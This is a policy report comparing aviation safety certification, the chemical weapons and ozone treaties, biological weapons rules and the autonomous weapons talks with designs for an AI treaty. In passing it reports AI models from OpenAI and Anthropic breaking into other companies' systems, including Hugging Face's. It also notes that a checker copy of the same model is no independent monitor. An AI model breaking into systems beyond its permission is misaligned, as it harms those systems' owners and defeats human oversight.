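ICAO has few ways to punish a state. Its Council can report violations to the other members and decide disputes between them. If it finds that an airline is defying a final decision, all members must close their airspace to that airline, and a state in default loses its vote. Governments have seldom brought disputes this far. In May 2025 the Council found that Russia had breached its obligations when a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. Russia rejected the finding.

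ICAO's main tool is its audit programme, which checks whether a state has the laws, inspectors and technical expertise to supervise its airlines. ICAO reports that the worldwide average score reached 69 percent in 2025 and that more states met the target level than before. The weakest areas were fixing known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out continuing inspections. Many governments therefore find it harder to apply aviation rules than to write them. According to ICAO's *Annual Report 2025*, the organization also uses the findings to revise its standards and decide where states need help.

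A poor ICAO audit does not ground any airline, so the pressure to comply comes from countries with large aviation markets. In 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing whether foreign governments supervised their airlines to ICAO's standards. ICAO did not make its own audits compulsory until 1999.

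The FAA puts a country in Category 1 if its regulator meets ICAO's standards and in Category 2 if it does not. A country can fail because it lacks the necessary laws, trained staff or inspection procedures. When Bahrain received its first Category 1 rating in 2024, its airlines could fly to the United States and sell seats jointly with American carriers without limitation, according to the FAA's *Bahrain Achieves its First Safety Assessment Rating* (2024). When the FAA downgraded Costa Rica in 2019, Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing American services but not add new ones, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. The FAA has also downgraded larger countries, including India in 2014 and Mexico in 2021, both of which later regained Category 1.

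The EU goes further and publishes a list of airlines that may not fly there. As of November 2026 it banned 154 airlines, 126 of them from 16 countries whose regulators the European Commission considered inadequate, according to KT Press' *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026). Twelve of those countries are in Africa. China's aviation law recognises foreign certificates and crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards.

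For example, the Commission banned Tanzania's national carrier, Air Tanzania, in December 2024 and extended the ban to every Tanzanian airline in June 2025, citing a shortage of qualified staff and weak supervision of flights and aircraft. EU experts visited in September 2026 to check on reforms, and the EU's aviation safety agency has set aside €2 million to help. The ban remains in place, as TanzaniaInvest's *EU Ban on 34 Tanzania Airlines Remains in Place* reports.

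A ban on a whole country also covers airlines that may be safe, because nobody has assessed each airline individually. The Commission can make exceptions, and it lets two Angolan carriers fly while banning the rest. But by default the airline has to show that it is safe, and an AI scheme that judged countries would put the same burden on a careful company in a badly regulated country.

The effect on governments varies. In June 2026 the European Commission removed all Kyrgyz airlines from the list because the country had improved its safety oversight (*Commission updates EU Air Safety List*, 2026). They had been on it for twenty years, so although the ban may have encouraged the reforms, it did not bring them about quickly.

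The standards were harder to enforce against Russia. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western sanctions required leasing companies to take back their aircraft, but Russia moved hundreds of the planes onto its own register. That April, the EU added 21 Russian airlines to its list of banned airlines because Russia was letting them fly foreign-owned aircraft without valid certificates. The listing had little effect, since sanctions had already closed EU airspace to Russian planes. The airlines kept flying within Russia and to countries that still accepted them.

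### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

ICAO's airworthiness standards are fairly general. The best-known numerical limits on system failures come from guidance that American and European regulators issue for large aeroplanes, which sorts possible failures by how much harm they would do and requires the more harmful ones to be rarer.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed average rate per flight hour |
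|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | May exceed 10^-5 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margin, possible injuries | Up to 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Up to 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Up to 10^-9 |

The last figure, one failure in a billion flight hours, comes from a short calculation. Accident records from earlier decades suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. About a tenth of those accidents had come from failures of the aircraft's systems, and the rest from causes such as pilot error and weather. The systems as a whole could therefore cause one catastrophe per ten million hours. The regulators then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 different failure conditions that could destroy it, and gave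 each an equal share:

10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The figure of 100 possible catastrophic failures was assumed rather than counted, so the permitted rate is partly a convention, like the IAEA's significant quantities. A fleet of a thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year logs three million hours a year. At the permitted rate, a given catastrophic failure would occur in that fleet about once every 333 years, and any one of the 100 about once every 3.3 years.

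Airlines now do considerably better than the historical starting point. ICAO counted four fatal accidents in 2025 on about 38 million scheduled flights by aeroplanes above 5.7 tonnes. If the average flight lasted two hours, that was one fatal accident per 19 million hours. Deaths still rose, from 296 in 2024 to 387 in 2025, because a single crash killed 260 people.

Manufacturers cannot test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate its failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10^-5 × 10^-5, or 10^-10. This calculation is valid only if nothing can disable both systems at once. Regulators therefore also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

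Regulators grade software by the worst harm it could contribute to, and demand more thorough design records, reviews and tests as the potential harm increases. They don't ask for a failure probability, because software does not wear out at a measurable rate.

### Why AI has no comparable number

Nobody can yet do the same calculation for AI, partly because there is no agreed unit of exposure. Flight hours are similar enough to add up, but an hour in which a chatbot drafts emails is a poor guide to an hour in which the same model runs a company's network. To turn incidents such as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models into a rate, regulators would also need a common way of counting the tests in which nothing went wrong.

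Engineers can list the ways a hydraulic pump might fail, such as stopping, leaking or overheating. Researchers understand some of what goes on inside a large AI model, but not well enough to make a similar list. Backup systems also help less with AI, because copies of a model have the same weights. A prompt that defeats one copy will usually defeat the others, so a second copy that checks the first is not an independent safeguard.

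People also cause some AI failures deliberately. Attackers look for prompts that make a model help with a weapon, so the failure rate depends on how hard they try. Aviation has a similar problem with hijackers, and handles it through separate security rules instead of a one-in-a-billion failure target.

Testing alone cannot fill the gap. If a system runs for *n* hours without a failure, that shows with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Showing a rate below 10^-9 per hour would therefore take about three billion hours without a failure. A popular chatbot could log that many if 100 million people used it for 30 hours each. But most of those hours would be ordinary conversations, all would come after release, and the company might well replace the model before they were over.

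The aviation practices that don't require estimating probabilities seem most useful for AI. An AI treaty could grade systems by the worst harm they could contribute to, as regulators do with aircraft software, and require more evidence of safety for higher grades. It could also copy Article 26 of the Chicago Convention, which requires a state to investigate a serious accident to a foreign aircraft on its territory, let the aircraft's home country send observers, and share the findings with that country. Decades of such investigations produced the statistics behind the one-in-a-billion figure, and AI regulators would need to start collecting similar data.

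### A missing superpower and a broken certificate

ICAO took a long time to reach near-universal membership. The Soviet Union stayed away from the Chicago conference and did not join until 1970, so for a quarter of a century ICAO wrote the world's aviation rules without one of the two superpowers. International flying still grew in that period. Soviet and Western governments negotiated air services bilaterally, and direct flights between Moscow and New York began in 1968.

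This is encouraging for people who would start an AI treaty with a small group, since the group could grow later, but less so about safety in the meantime. An unsafe Soviet airliner mainly endangered the people on board, and a Western government could refuse to let it land. A dangerous AI model developed outside a treaty could harm people in countries that had banned it.

The second problem arose inside the system and involved two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. On 29 October 2018 a plane flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to stop it.

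Under the grading system described above, Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of the software in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The lower grade allowed the design to rely on one sensor. The FAA had approved the aircraft after delegating much of the checking to Boeing employees, and other regulators had largely accepted its judgement. They did so mostly under bilateral agreements between regulators, since Article 33 concerns the certificate for each individual plane.

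After the second crash, China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March, and European regulators followed the next day. The FAA first said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, then grounded it on 13 March. The FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft to fly in November 2020. Europe's regulator carried out its own review and approved it two months later. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the 737 MAX until January 2023.

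The affair showed how much mutual recognition depends on trust in the regulator that does the original work. One strength was that governments had kept the power to close their own airspace and could act within days. An AI agreement based on countries recognising one another's tests would need a similar emergency power. Governments would probably have to use it more often, because AI regulators have less experience than the FAA and depend at least as much on the companies they supervise.

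### Certifying governments instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed proposal for applying the aviation model to AI. It calls for states to set up an International AI Organization that would certify governments, leaving each government to license its own companies. To be certified, a country would have to write the international standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. The proposal focuses on frontier AI and leaves out systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence.

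The standards might require three kinds of licence. Developers would need the first to build and release a model above a compute threshold. The proposal gives 10^24 operations as an example, which is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Companies that train such models would need the second, which would depend on their security and past conduct. Data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips would need the third. They could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies, and they would have to report customers who were training frontier models.

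Trade limits would enforce certification. Participating states would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling AI chips to those countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* similarly suggests that only countries with a certified regime for frontier AI be allowed to import the most advanced chips. The ozone treaty also restricts trade with countries that stay out.

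Trager and colleagues go beyond the aviation model by proposing that a country could lose its own certificate unless its laws imposed the trade limits. In aviation, a government in the FAA's position can choose whether to keep unsafe airlines out, and may let them in to avoid a quarrel. Under the proposal, enforcement would happen by default, and governments would have to cooperate to avoid it. But if one of the largest markets left, others might follow and the stricter agreement could collapse.

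Certifying governments rather than companies would also protect trade secrets. An international inspector who examined a leading company closely enough to judge its safety would probably learn how it trained its models. National regulators would do that work instead and pass on much less to the new organisation. Small countries that could not afford their own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

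Some of the secrecy problem would remain. Suppose a company finds a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute. An international compute threshold would then be ten times too high for that company's models, but its government might not want to tell rivals that the method exists. Trager and colleagues suggest following the example of the IAEA, which receives intelligence from governments under strict confidentiality. They concede that states at the frontier would sometimes still refuse to share such information.

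The scheme might not need a treaty, since the pressure to comply would come from national trade laws. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, works this way without a founding treaty. The share of countries that complied with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, but that figure mainly reflects whether countries have passed the required laws, and enforcement has lagged. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) groups ICAO with FATF and the International Maritime Organization, which audits how governments regulate shipping, as bodies that monitor whether states adopt good rules.

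Trager and colleagues cite the fall in annual civil aviation accidents, from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, as evidence that such regimes work, since airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers in 2019. It is hard to say how much of this improvement ICAO brought about, because better engines, radar and flight simulators arrived in the same decades and airlines had strong commercial reasons to avoid crashes. The proposal also cites evidence that trade-related treaties work better than others, but that evidence has the weaknesses discussed in connection with the Council of Europe's convention.

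### Where the comparison with aviation weakens

Airlines benefit directly from following common rules, because their pilots have to understand foreign controllers and their planes have to fit foreign runways and carry radios that work abroad. A country that invented its own system would mostly hurt itself. AI companies also gain something from common rules, since one set of tests is cheaper than ten. But an AI model runs just as well on a foreign computer whether it was carefully tested for safety or not tested at all.

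Aircraft are also easy to stop, because they are large and registered and have to land where officials have the right to search them and check their papers. By contrast, a thief can copy an AI model's weights onto a few disks, and people abroad can use a model over the internet without any physical goods crossing a border. The proposed import ban would be even harder to apply to ordinary goods, because a customs officer cannot tell by looking at a chair whether an uncertified AI model helped to design it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products and expect that export controls would have to develop further.

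Import limits would also put no pressure on a company that trained a powerful model and used it only for its own research, because it would have no sales to lose. Such a model could still do harm if it escaped or was stolen. The licensing rules would cover the company if its government enforced them.

The limits on chips look much stronger, since few companies can make the most advanced ones and countries that want to build AI need them. For a medium-sized country that hopes to develop an AI industry, access to chips and to the American or European market could matter at least as much as landing rights do to Tanzania. That access would matter less to a country that could make its own chips or had already bought enough.

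Military value is the hardest obstacle to regulating AI like aviation. The Chicago Convention can leave out military aircraft because a country that accepts safety rules for its airliners gives up no military advantage. The same AI model, however, can answer customers' questions and search for weaknesses in an enemy's networks. A government that limited its civilian developers might therefore fall behind militarily, but exempting every model with a military use might exempt most of the strongest. Trager and colleagues reply that private companies do most frontier development, so the serious risks are likely to appear first in civilian systems. They see a civilian regime as a way to test methods that might later apply to armed forces.

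ICAO also depends on the great powers wanting roughly the same thing, and Trager and colleagues say those powers agree less about AI. They recommend giving the leading AI states a larger say in the new organisation, perhaps through reserved seats like those the IAEA's Board keeps for countries advanced in nuclear technology. They would also start with a smaller group of states if a global agreement took too long. *International AI Institutions* is more cautious about precedents this old, noting that governments now tend to extend existing rules or adapt existing organisations instead of founding new ones, and that the United States has moved towards non-binding agreements.

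No large market has had to use aviation's trade pressure against an equal. The FAA has downgraded India and Mexico, and the EU has banned the airlines of Tanzania and Kyrgyzstan. When China and the EU lost confidence in the FAA's judgement of the 737 MAX, they grounded only that aircraft and kept their airspace open to the rest of the American fleet. Under the AI proposal, the organisation might have to refuse a certificate to the United States or China, and its other members would then have to stop trading in AI with a country whose models and chips many of them use.

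## The chemical weapons and ozone treaties: graded lists in binding law

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the ozone treaty are the closest treaty precedents for the risk tiers that an AI treaty might use. Both list the substances they control, rank them by danger and set duties for each rank. Nearly every country has joined both treaties. Both also restrict trade with countries that stay out, as Trager and colleagues propose for AI.

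### Three lists of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. Its 193 parties promise never to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they have. Israel has signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a body in The Hague modelled on the IAEA, inspects both military sites and ordinary chemical factories.

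The negotiators decided which factories need attention by sorting chemicals into three lists, called schedules, based on how useful each chemical is as a weapon and how much civilian industry needs it. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* presents the criteria as factors for states to weigh, so states have some discretion. The quantities come from the OPCW's full text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

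| List | Examples | Main criteria | Site must declare | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Developed or used as a weapon, or similar to one; little or no peaceful use | Nearly all production; research and medical laboratories making under 100 g a year are exempt | Every declared site |
| Schedule 2 | BZ, amiton, thiodiglycol | Significant risk as a weapon or ingredient; not made in large commercial quantities | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
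| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, chloropicrin | Past or possible use as a weapon or ingredient; may be made in large commercial quantities | Above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many industrial products | None; the plants could switch to making weapons | Above 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Above 200 tonnes |

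The same tonnage can therefore bring different duties. A factory that makes 5 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas, must declare it but is not subject to routine inspections. A factory that makes 5 tonnes a year of phosgene, which plastics manufacturers use and which killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War, does not have to declare it. A country with 5 tonnes of sarin would breach the convention, which allows each state at most one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.

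Sites must declare Schedule 2 activity at one-tenth of the quantity that makes them subject to inspection, according to guidance from the UK government (2025). The OPCW therefore knows about many more sites than it visits. Inspections also become lighter further down the lists. A Schedule 2 site gets at least 48 hours' notice of a visit that can last 96 hours, while a Schedule 3 site gets at least 120 hours' notice of a visit that normally lasts no more than 24. The OPCW chooses Schedule 3 sites by weighted random selection, within a limit for each country. That limit is three inspections a year plus 5 percent of the country's declared sites in the bottom two rows of the table, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites would receive at most eight inspections of them a year.

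Private companies own most of these plants, so the convention is a useful precedent for inspecting AI developers. Governments agreed to let international inspectors into commercial sites that hold trade secrets, under detailed confidentiality rules. However, governments can limit this commitment through domestic law. The convention allows no reservations to its articles, but a 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis.

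### The ban beneath the lists

The schedules determine which chemicals the OPCW monitors, but under the Annex they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". That definition is in Article II of the convention, and it determines what is illegal. It covers every toxic chemical, and every ingredient of one, unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

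Chlorine, for example, is on none of the schedules, and industry uses millions of tonnes of it a year, but a government that uses it as a weapon still violates the convention.

The wording on types and quantities matters because intentions are hard to prove. A laboratory with a few grams of sarin may well be testing gas masks, but a government with 50 tonnes cannot credibly claim that purpose.

The general ban also covers weapons that the negotiators left off the lists. In March 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed in secret. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The attack was an illegal use of a toxic chemical even though no Novichok was on the lists at the time, but governments had no specific duty to declare Novichoks.

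The parties closed that gap through a procedure for technical changes. A state proposes a new entry, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council makes a recommendation. If the Council is in favour and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days after the OPCW announces the approval. If a party objects, the conference of all parties decides. Without objections, the process takes about a year. Amending the convention's articles, by contrast, requires a majority of all parties to vote in favour and none against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify the change.

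In November 2019 the conference adopted two proposals by consensus, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and the other from Russia. They added four entries to Schedule 1, three of them for Novichok-type agents. These were the first additions to the schedules. They took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack, and no government had to ratify them.

An entry can cover a whole family of related chemicals, so a weapon-maker cannot escape the list just by altering a molecule slightly. By the end of 2023 governments had declared 2,236 different scheduled chemicals, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* from NACWC, the Indian authority for the convention. Entries in an AI treaty could likewise cover a dangerous model and every version that developers later derive from it.

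### Challenge inspections and the Syrian case

The procedure for technical changes does not apply to the rules on challenge inspections, the convention's strongest power. Any party can demand an inspection anywhere on another party's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote (31 of 41 members) within 12 hours of the request.

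No government used the power to demand an inspection of another state in the convention's first quarter-century. After the Salisbury attack, Britain asked OPCW experts to confirm which poison the attackers had used, but did not demand an inspection in Russia. An accuser has to submit its evidence, which may reveal intelligence sources, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim innocence. The power may still deter some cheating, though nobody can measure how much.

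An accused state can also limit what inspectors see. It can delay their access to the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, cover sensitive equipment and log off computers. Inspectors looking for chemicals can often work around this because residues stay on pipes and walls, but in an AI data centre they would be there to examine the computers themselves.

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. But the Syrian government kept using chemical weapons, and OPCW investigators later blamed its air force for several sarin and chlorine attacks. They could assign blame only because the parties had voted in 2018, over Russia's opposition, to give the organisation that task.

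In April 2021 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended some of Syria's rights in the OPCW, including its vote. The convention also lets them refer grave cases to the UN Security Council, but *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Russia used its veto there to protect Syria. Inspectors had detected the violations, but the Council could not agree on a response. The IAEA had met a similar obstacle over North Korea. Syria's new government promised to cooperate with the OPCW after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024.

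The convention's clearest achievement is the destruction of old stockpiles. By July 2023 its parties had destroyed, under OPCW supervision, all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. This is weaker as evidence that a treaty can make great powers give up a weapon they want, because the United States and the Soviet Union, which owned most of the stock, had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of it.

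### Weighing the gases that destroy ozone

The *Montreal Protocol* of 1987 controls gases that damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. The protocol gives each gas a number, its ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage done by one tonne of the gas compared with one tonne of CFC-11. Under UNEP's *Article 3*, the text of that article published by the UN Environment Programme, each country multiplies its tonnage of each gas by the gas's potential and adds up the results for each group of gases:

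controlled total = sum of (tonnes × ozone-depleting potential)

UNEP's *Annex A* lists an ozone-depleting potential of 1.0 for CFC-11 and 0.6 for CFC-115. A country that produces 100 tonnes of each has a total of 100 × 1.0 + 100 × 0.6 = 160. To halve that total to 80, it could make 80 fewer tonnes of CFC-11, or stop making CFC-115 and cut CFC-11 by 20 tonnes. The protocol limits the total and leaves the choice to the government. Cuts in CFCs cannot make up for excess halons, a group of gases used in fire extinguishers, because each group has its own limit.

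The weights vary widely. A hundred tonnes of halon-1301, with a potential of 10, count as 1,000. The same amount of HCFC-22, a later substitute for CFCs, counts as 5.5 because UNEP's *Annex C* gives it a potential of 0.055.

The Montreal Protocol controls production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. These amounts are easier to measure than the gas that leaks from millions of refrigerators, because factories and customs offices keep records. Regulators make a similar choice when they use training compute as a proxy for the danger of an AI model.

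The weights are exact, but they measure only damage to the ozone layer. Companies replaced many ozone-destroying gases with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment to phase down HFCs too, and had to add a second set of weights for global warming (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 7–11 July 2025*, 2025). An AI treaty that measured only training compute could likewise encourage developers to shift more of the computing from training to when people use the model.

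### Rules that tighten without ratification

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the parties promised only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, but the protocol let them go further without new ratifications. Under UNEP's *Article 2*, the parties can adjust the weights assigned to the chemicals and the size and timing of cuts. They must try for consensus, but as a last resort a two-thirds majority is enough if it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the UN formally notifies them.

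Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned the promise to halve CFC use into a complete phase-out by 1996 in developed countries, apart from essential uses. The 1993 edition of the UN's *Montreal Protocol Handbook* printed the 1992 adjustments in place of the original wording. Further adjustments that the parties adopted in December 1995 took effect for CFCs and several other groups of gases on 5 August 1996, according to a UN notice held by the University of Oregon. A government that might never have persuaded its parliament to accept a total ban in 1987 could be bound by one a few years later.

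Under the original voting rule, a two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled gases, according to an earlier text published by UNEP. This gave the largest users considerable power to block decisions. The parties later replaced it with the separate majorities for developing and developed countries. The United States and China might accept majority decisions on AI thresholds more readily if votes depended partly on computing power, but other governments would probably object, as developing countries did to the ozone rule.

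Adjustments apply only to gases already on the lists. To add a new gas, the parties must adopt an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The protocol also has no general ban like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a company can sell a new ozone-destroying gas until the parties list it. The parties do tell one another about such gases, and five were under consideration in 2019, according to UNEP's *New Ozone-Depleting substances that have been reported by the Parties*.

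### Trade limits and money for holdouts

Every country has ratified the protocol (UNEP, 2018), partly because of its trade rules. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, parties must ban imports of the controlled gases from states that have not joined, and exports to them. The original protocol already contained trade bans, so countries knew from the start that if they stayed out, they could not trade CFCs with members.

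The same article covers states that join but reject a later amendment. The other members treat such a state as a non-member for any gas whose controls it has not accepted, so a government that refuses to ratify an amendment loses trade with them in that gas. The article exempts non-members that obey the rules and supply data to prove it, so the penalty is for harmful conduct rather than for refusing to sign.

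The negotiators also told the parties to study a much broader ban, which would block imports of products made with the controlled gases but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. The parties concluded in 1993 that this was not feasible. Customs officers can find little sign of the solvent on a finished circuit board. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose for goods made with uncertified AI would face the same problem.

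Developing countries objected for a different reason. Rich countries had caused most of the damage, and poorer ones still needed cheap refrigeration. The parties gave them extra time and money. Under UNEP's *Article 5*, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kg of the main gases per person each year could delay its cuts by ten years. The final CFC deadline for these countries was 2010, compared with 1996 for developed countries.

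In 1990 the parties also agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the additional cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory needed a $2 million production line to use a substitute gas, and would have spent $500,000 on a new line anyway, the incremental cost would be $1.5 million. Developing countries have the same voting power in the fund as the industrial countries that pay for it, which *The Multilateral Ozone Fund* calls an "almost revolutionary precedent". China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries had agreed to the fund. The fund paid out more than $2.5 billion in its first two decades.

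The world has phased out nearly 100 of these gases almost completely, according to the advocacy group IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026). The treaty was not the only cause. Consumers were boycotting spray cans in the 1970s. A small number of chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and some expected to sell the substitutes, so stricter rules could bring them business. Replacing the gases also cost much less than many had predicted.

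The protocol relies on governments to report their own figures, but scientists can check the overall result by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries had declared almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The parties set aside $400,000 in their 2025 budget to assess possible new sites for monitoring regional emissions, according to UNEP. An AI model, by contrast, gives off nothing that a distant station could identify, although a large data centre's electricity use may be visible.

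### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has the same kind of general ban as the chemical treaty. Its parties may not develop or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. But it has no schedules, no equivalent of the OPCW and no routine inspections. Since 1987 governments have been expected to submit yearly reports on topics such as their laboratories and disease outbreaks, and a support unit with three full-time staff handles the paperwork, according to Wasil and colleagues.

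The Soviet Union helped negotiate this treaty and was one of the three governments that held its official texts. In 1973, the year after signing it, the Soviet government set up a secret weapons programme called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed more than 50,000 people and produced and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, some of it prepared for delivery by intercontinental missiles.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but it had no right under the Biological Weapons Convention to send inspectors. The outside world learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after two senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

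Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose companies' secrets and still fail to catch cheats, who could hide their work in legitimate laboratories that nobody had to declare. The second argument is also a serious one for AI, since a rule covering only declared data centres would miss a secret one. But Wasil and colleagues conclude that the lack of verification allowed violations to continue, and they treat inspection as essential to any AI agreement.

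The contrast with the chemical treaty only partly supports them. The OPCW's inspectors did not stop Syria from using sarin, but they did provide evidence that other governments could act on, whereas the biological treaty left governments to rely on spies and defectors.

### What an AI treaty could borrow

The easiest feature to borrow is a general ban combined with a revisable list. An AI treaty could prohibit anyone from developing or using an AI system to cause mass casualties, and list dangerous capabilities that trigger declarations and inspections. The ban would apply immediately to a system built for that purpose, even if it used an unlisted capability. The parties could update the list later, as the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention did for Novichoks. The EU's AI Act had no such general ban, which is partly why lawmakers needed a new law to deal with nudifier apps.

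The chemical treaty's ban depends on purpose, which would make it harder to apply to AI than to chemicals. An inspector who finds 50 tonnes of sarin can infer a great deal about its purpose. But a hospital looking for software weaknesses to repair and a criminal looking for weaknesses to exploit may use the same number of copies of the same AI model. The treaty also allows work on protection against chemical weapons, and a similar exception for cyber defence could cover almost any model that is good at hacking.

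A purpose-based ban would also miss accidents, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, which OpenAI did not intend. To cover accidents, the treaty would need a second rule based on what a developer should have foreseen. The EU's 2026 ban on certain image generators already includes such a rule.

Measurement is the larger difficulty. Any competent laboratory can identify sarin, and laboratories in different countries would agree on the quantity. Evaluators have to infer an AI model's capabilities from tests, and the results can change with the instructions or tools they give the model. The parties to the Montreal Protocol sometimes revise the weight they assign to a gas, but the changes are small. In 1995 they lowered the figure for methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6.

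A similar weight for computing power would have to change much more. Suppose a company discovers a training method that needs a third as much computing for the same result. Regulators could count each operation with that method three times. A run of 4 × 10^25 operations would then count as 1.2 × 10^26 and cross a threshold of 10^26. The arithmetic is as simple as it is for CFCs, but the company might keep its method secret, whereas the gases' weights come from published science.

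An AI treaty could borrow other parts of the two treaties that don't depend on precise measurement. It could require developers to declare training runs at one-tenth of the size that allows inspections, for example at 10^25 operations if inspections start at 10^26. Its parties could agree on adjustment powers at the start, when nobody knows which countries will benefit from them.

Governments might still refuse to use those powers. They tightened the ozone rules as substitutes became available and giving up CFCs became cheaper. A state that agrees to limit its most capable AI may instead find restraint harder each year, because the systems it has given up keep becoming more useful.

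## The talks on autonomous weapons: prohibit some, regulate others

Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss weapons that choose their own targets. These talks are the longest-running attempt to write binding rules for a use of AI. Most of the governments involved want a two-tier treaty, which would ban autonomous weapons that armies cannot use lawfully or that humans cannot control, and regulate the rest. In November 2026 the governments extended the talks to 2028 without promising that the result would be binding.

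An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human approving the strike. Once someone activates it, its sensors and a stored target profile (a description of what to attack, such as the shape and heat of a tank) determine what it hits. The person who launched it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a pilot decides when to fire. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI, such as the guns warships have carried since about 1980 that can fire on incoming missiles without human approval.

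### From a 2013 report to the 2026 conference

In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, urged states to halt work on autonomous weapons until they had agreed on rules. In an interview with Mark Leon Goldberg, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traced the Geneva talks to that report.

Later that year the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) took up the question. The CCW is a 1980 treaty that limits weapons such as mines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and the parties then created a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At their 2021 review conference, the parties could agree only to keep talking. Fortune (2021) reported that the American delegate called this "a dream mandate" because it ruled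 nothing out, and that the roboticist and campaigner Noel Sharkey called it a complete failure.

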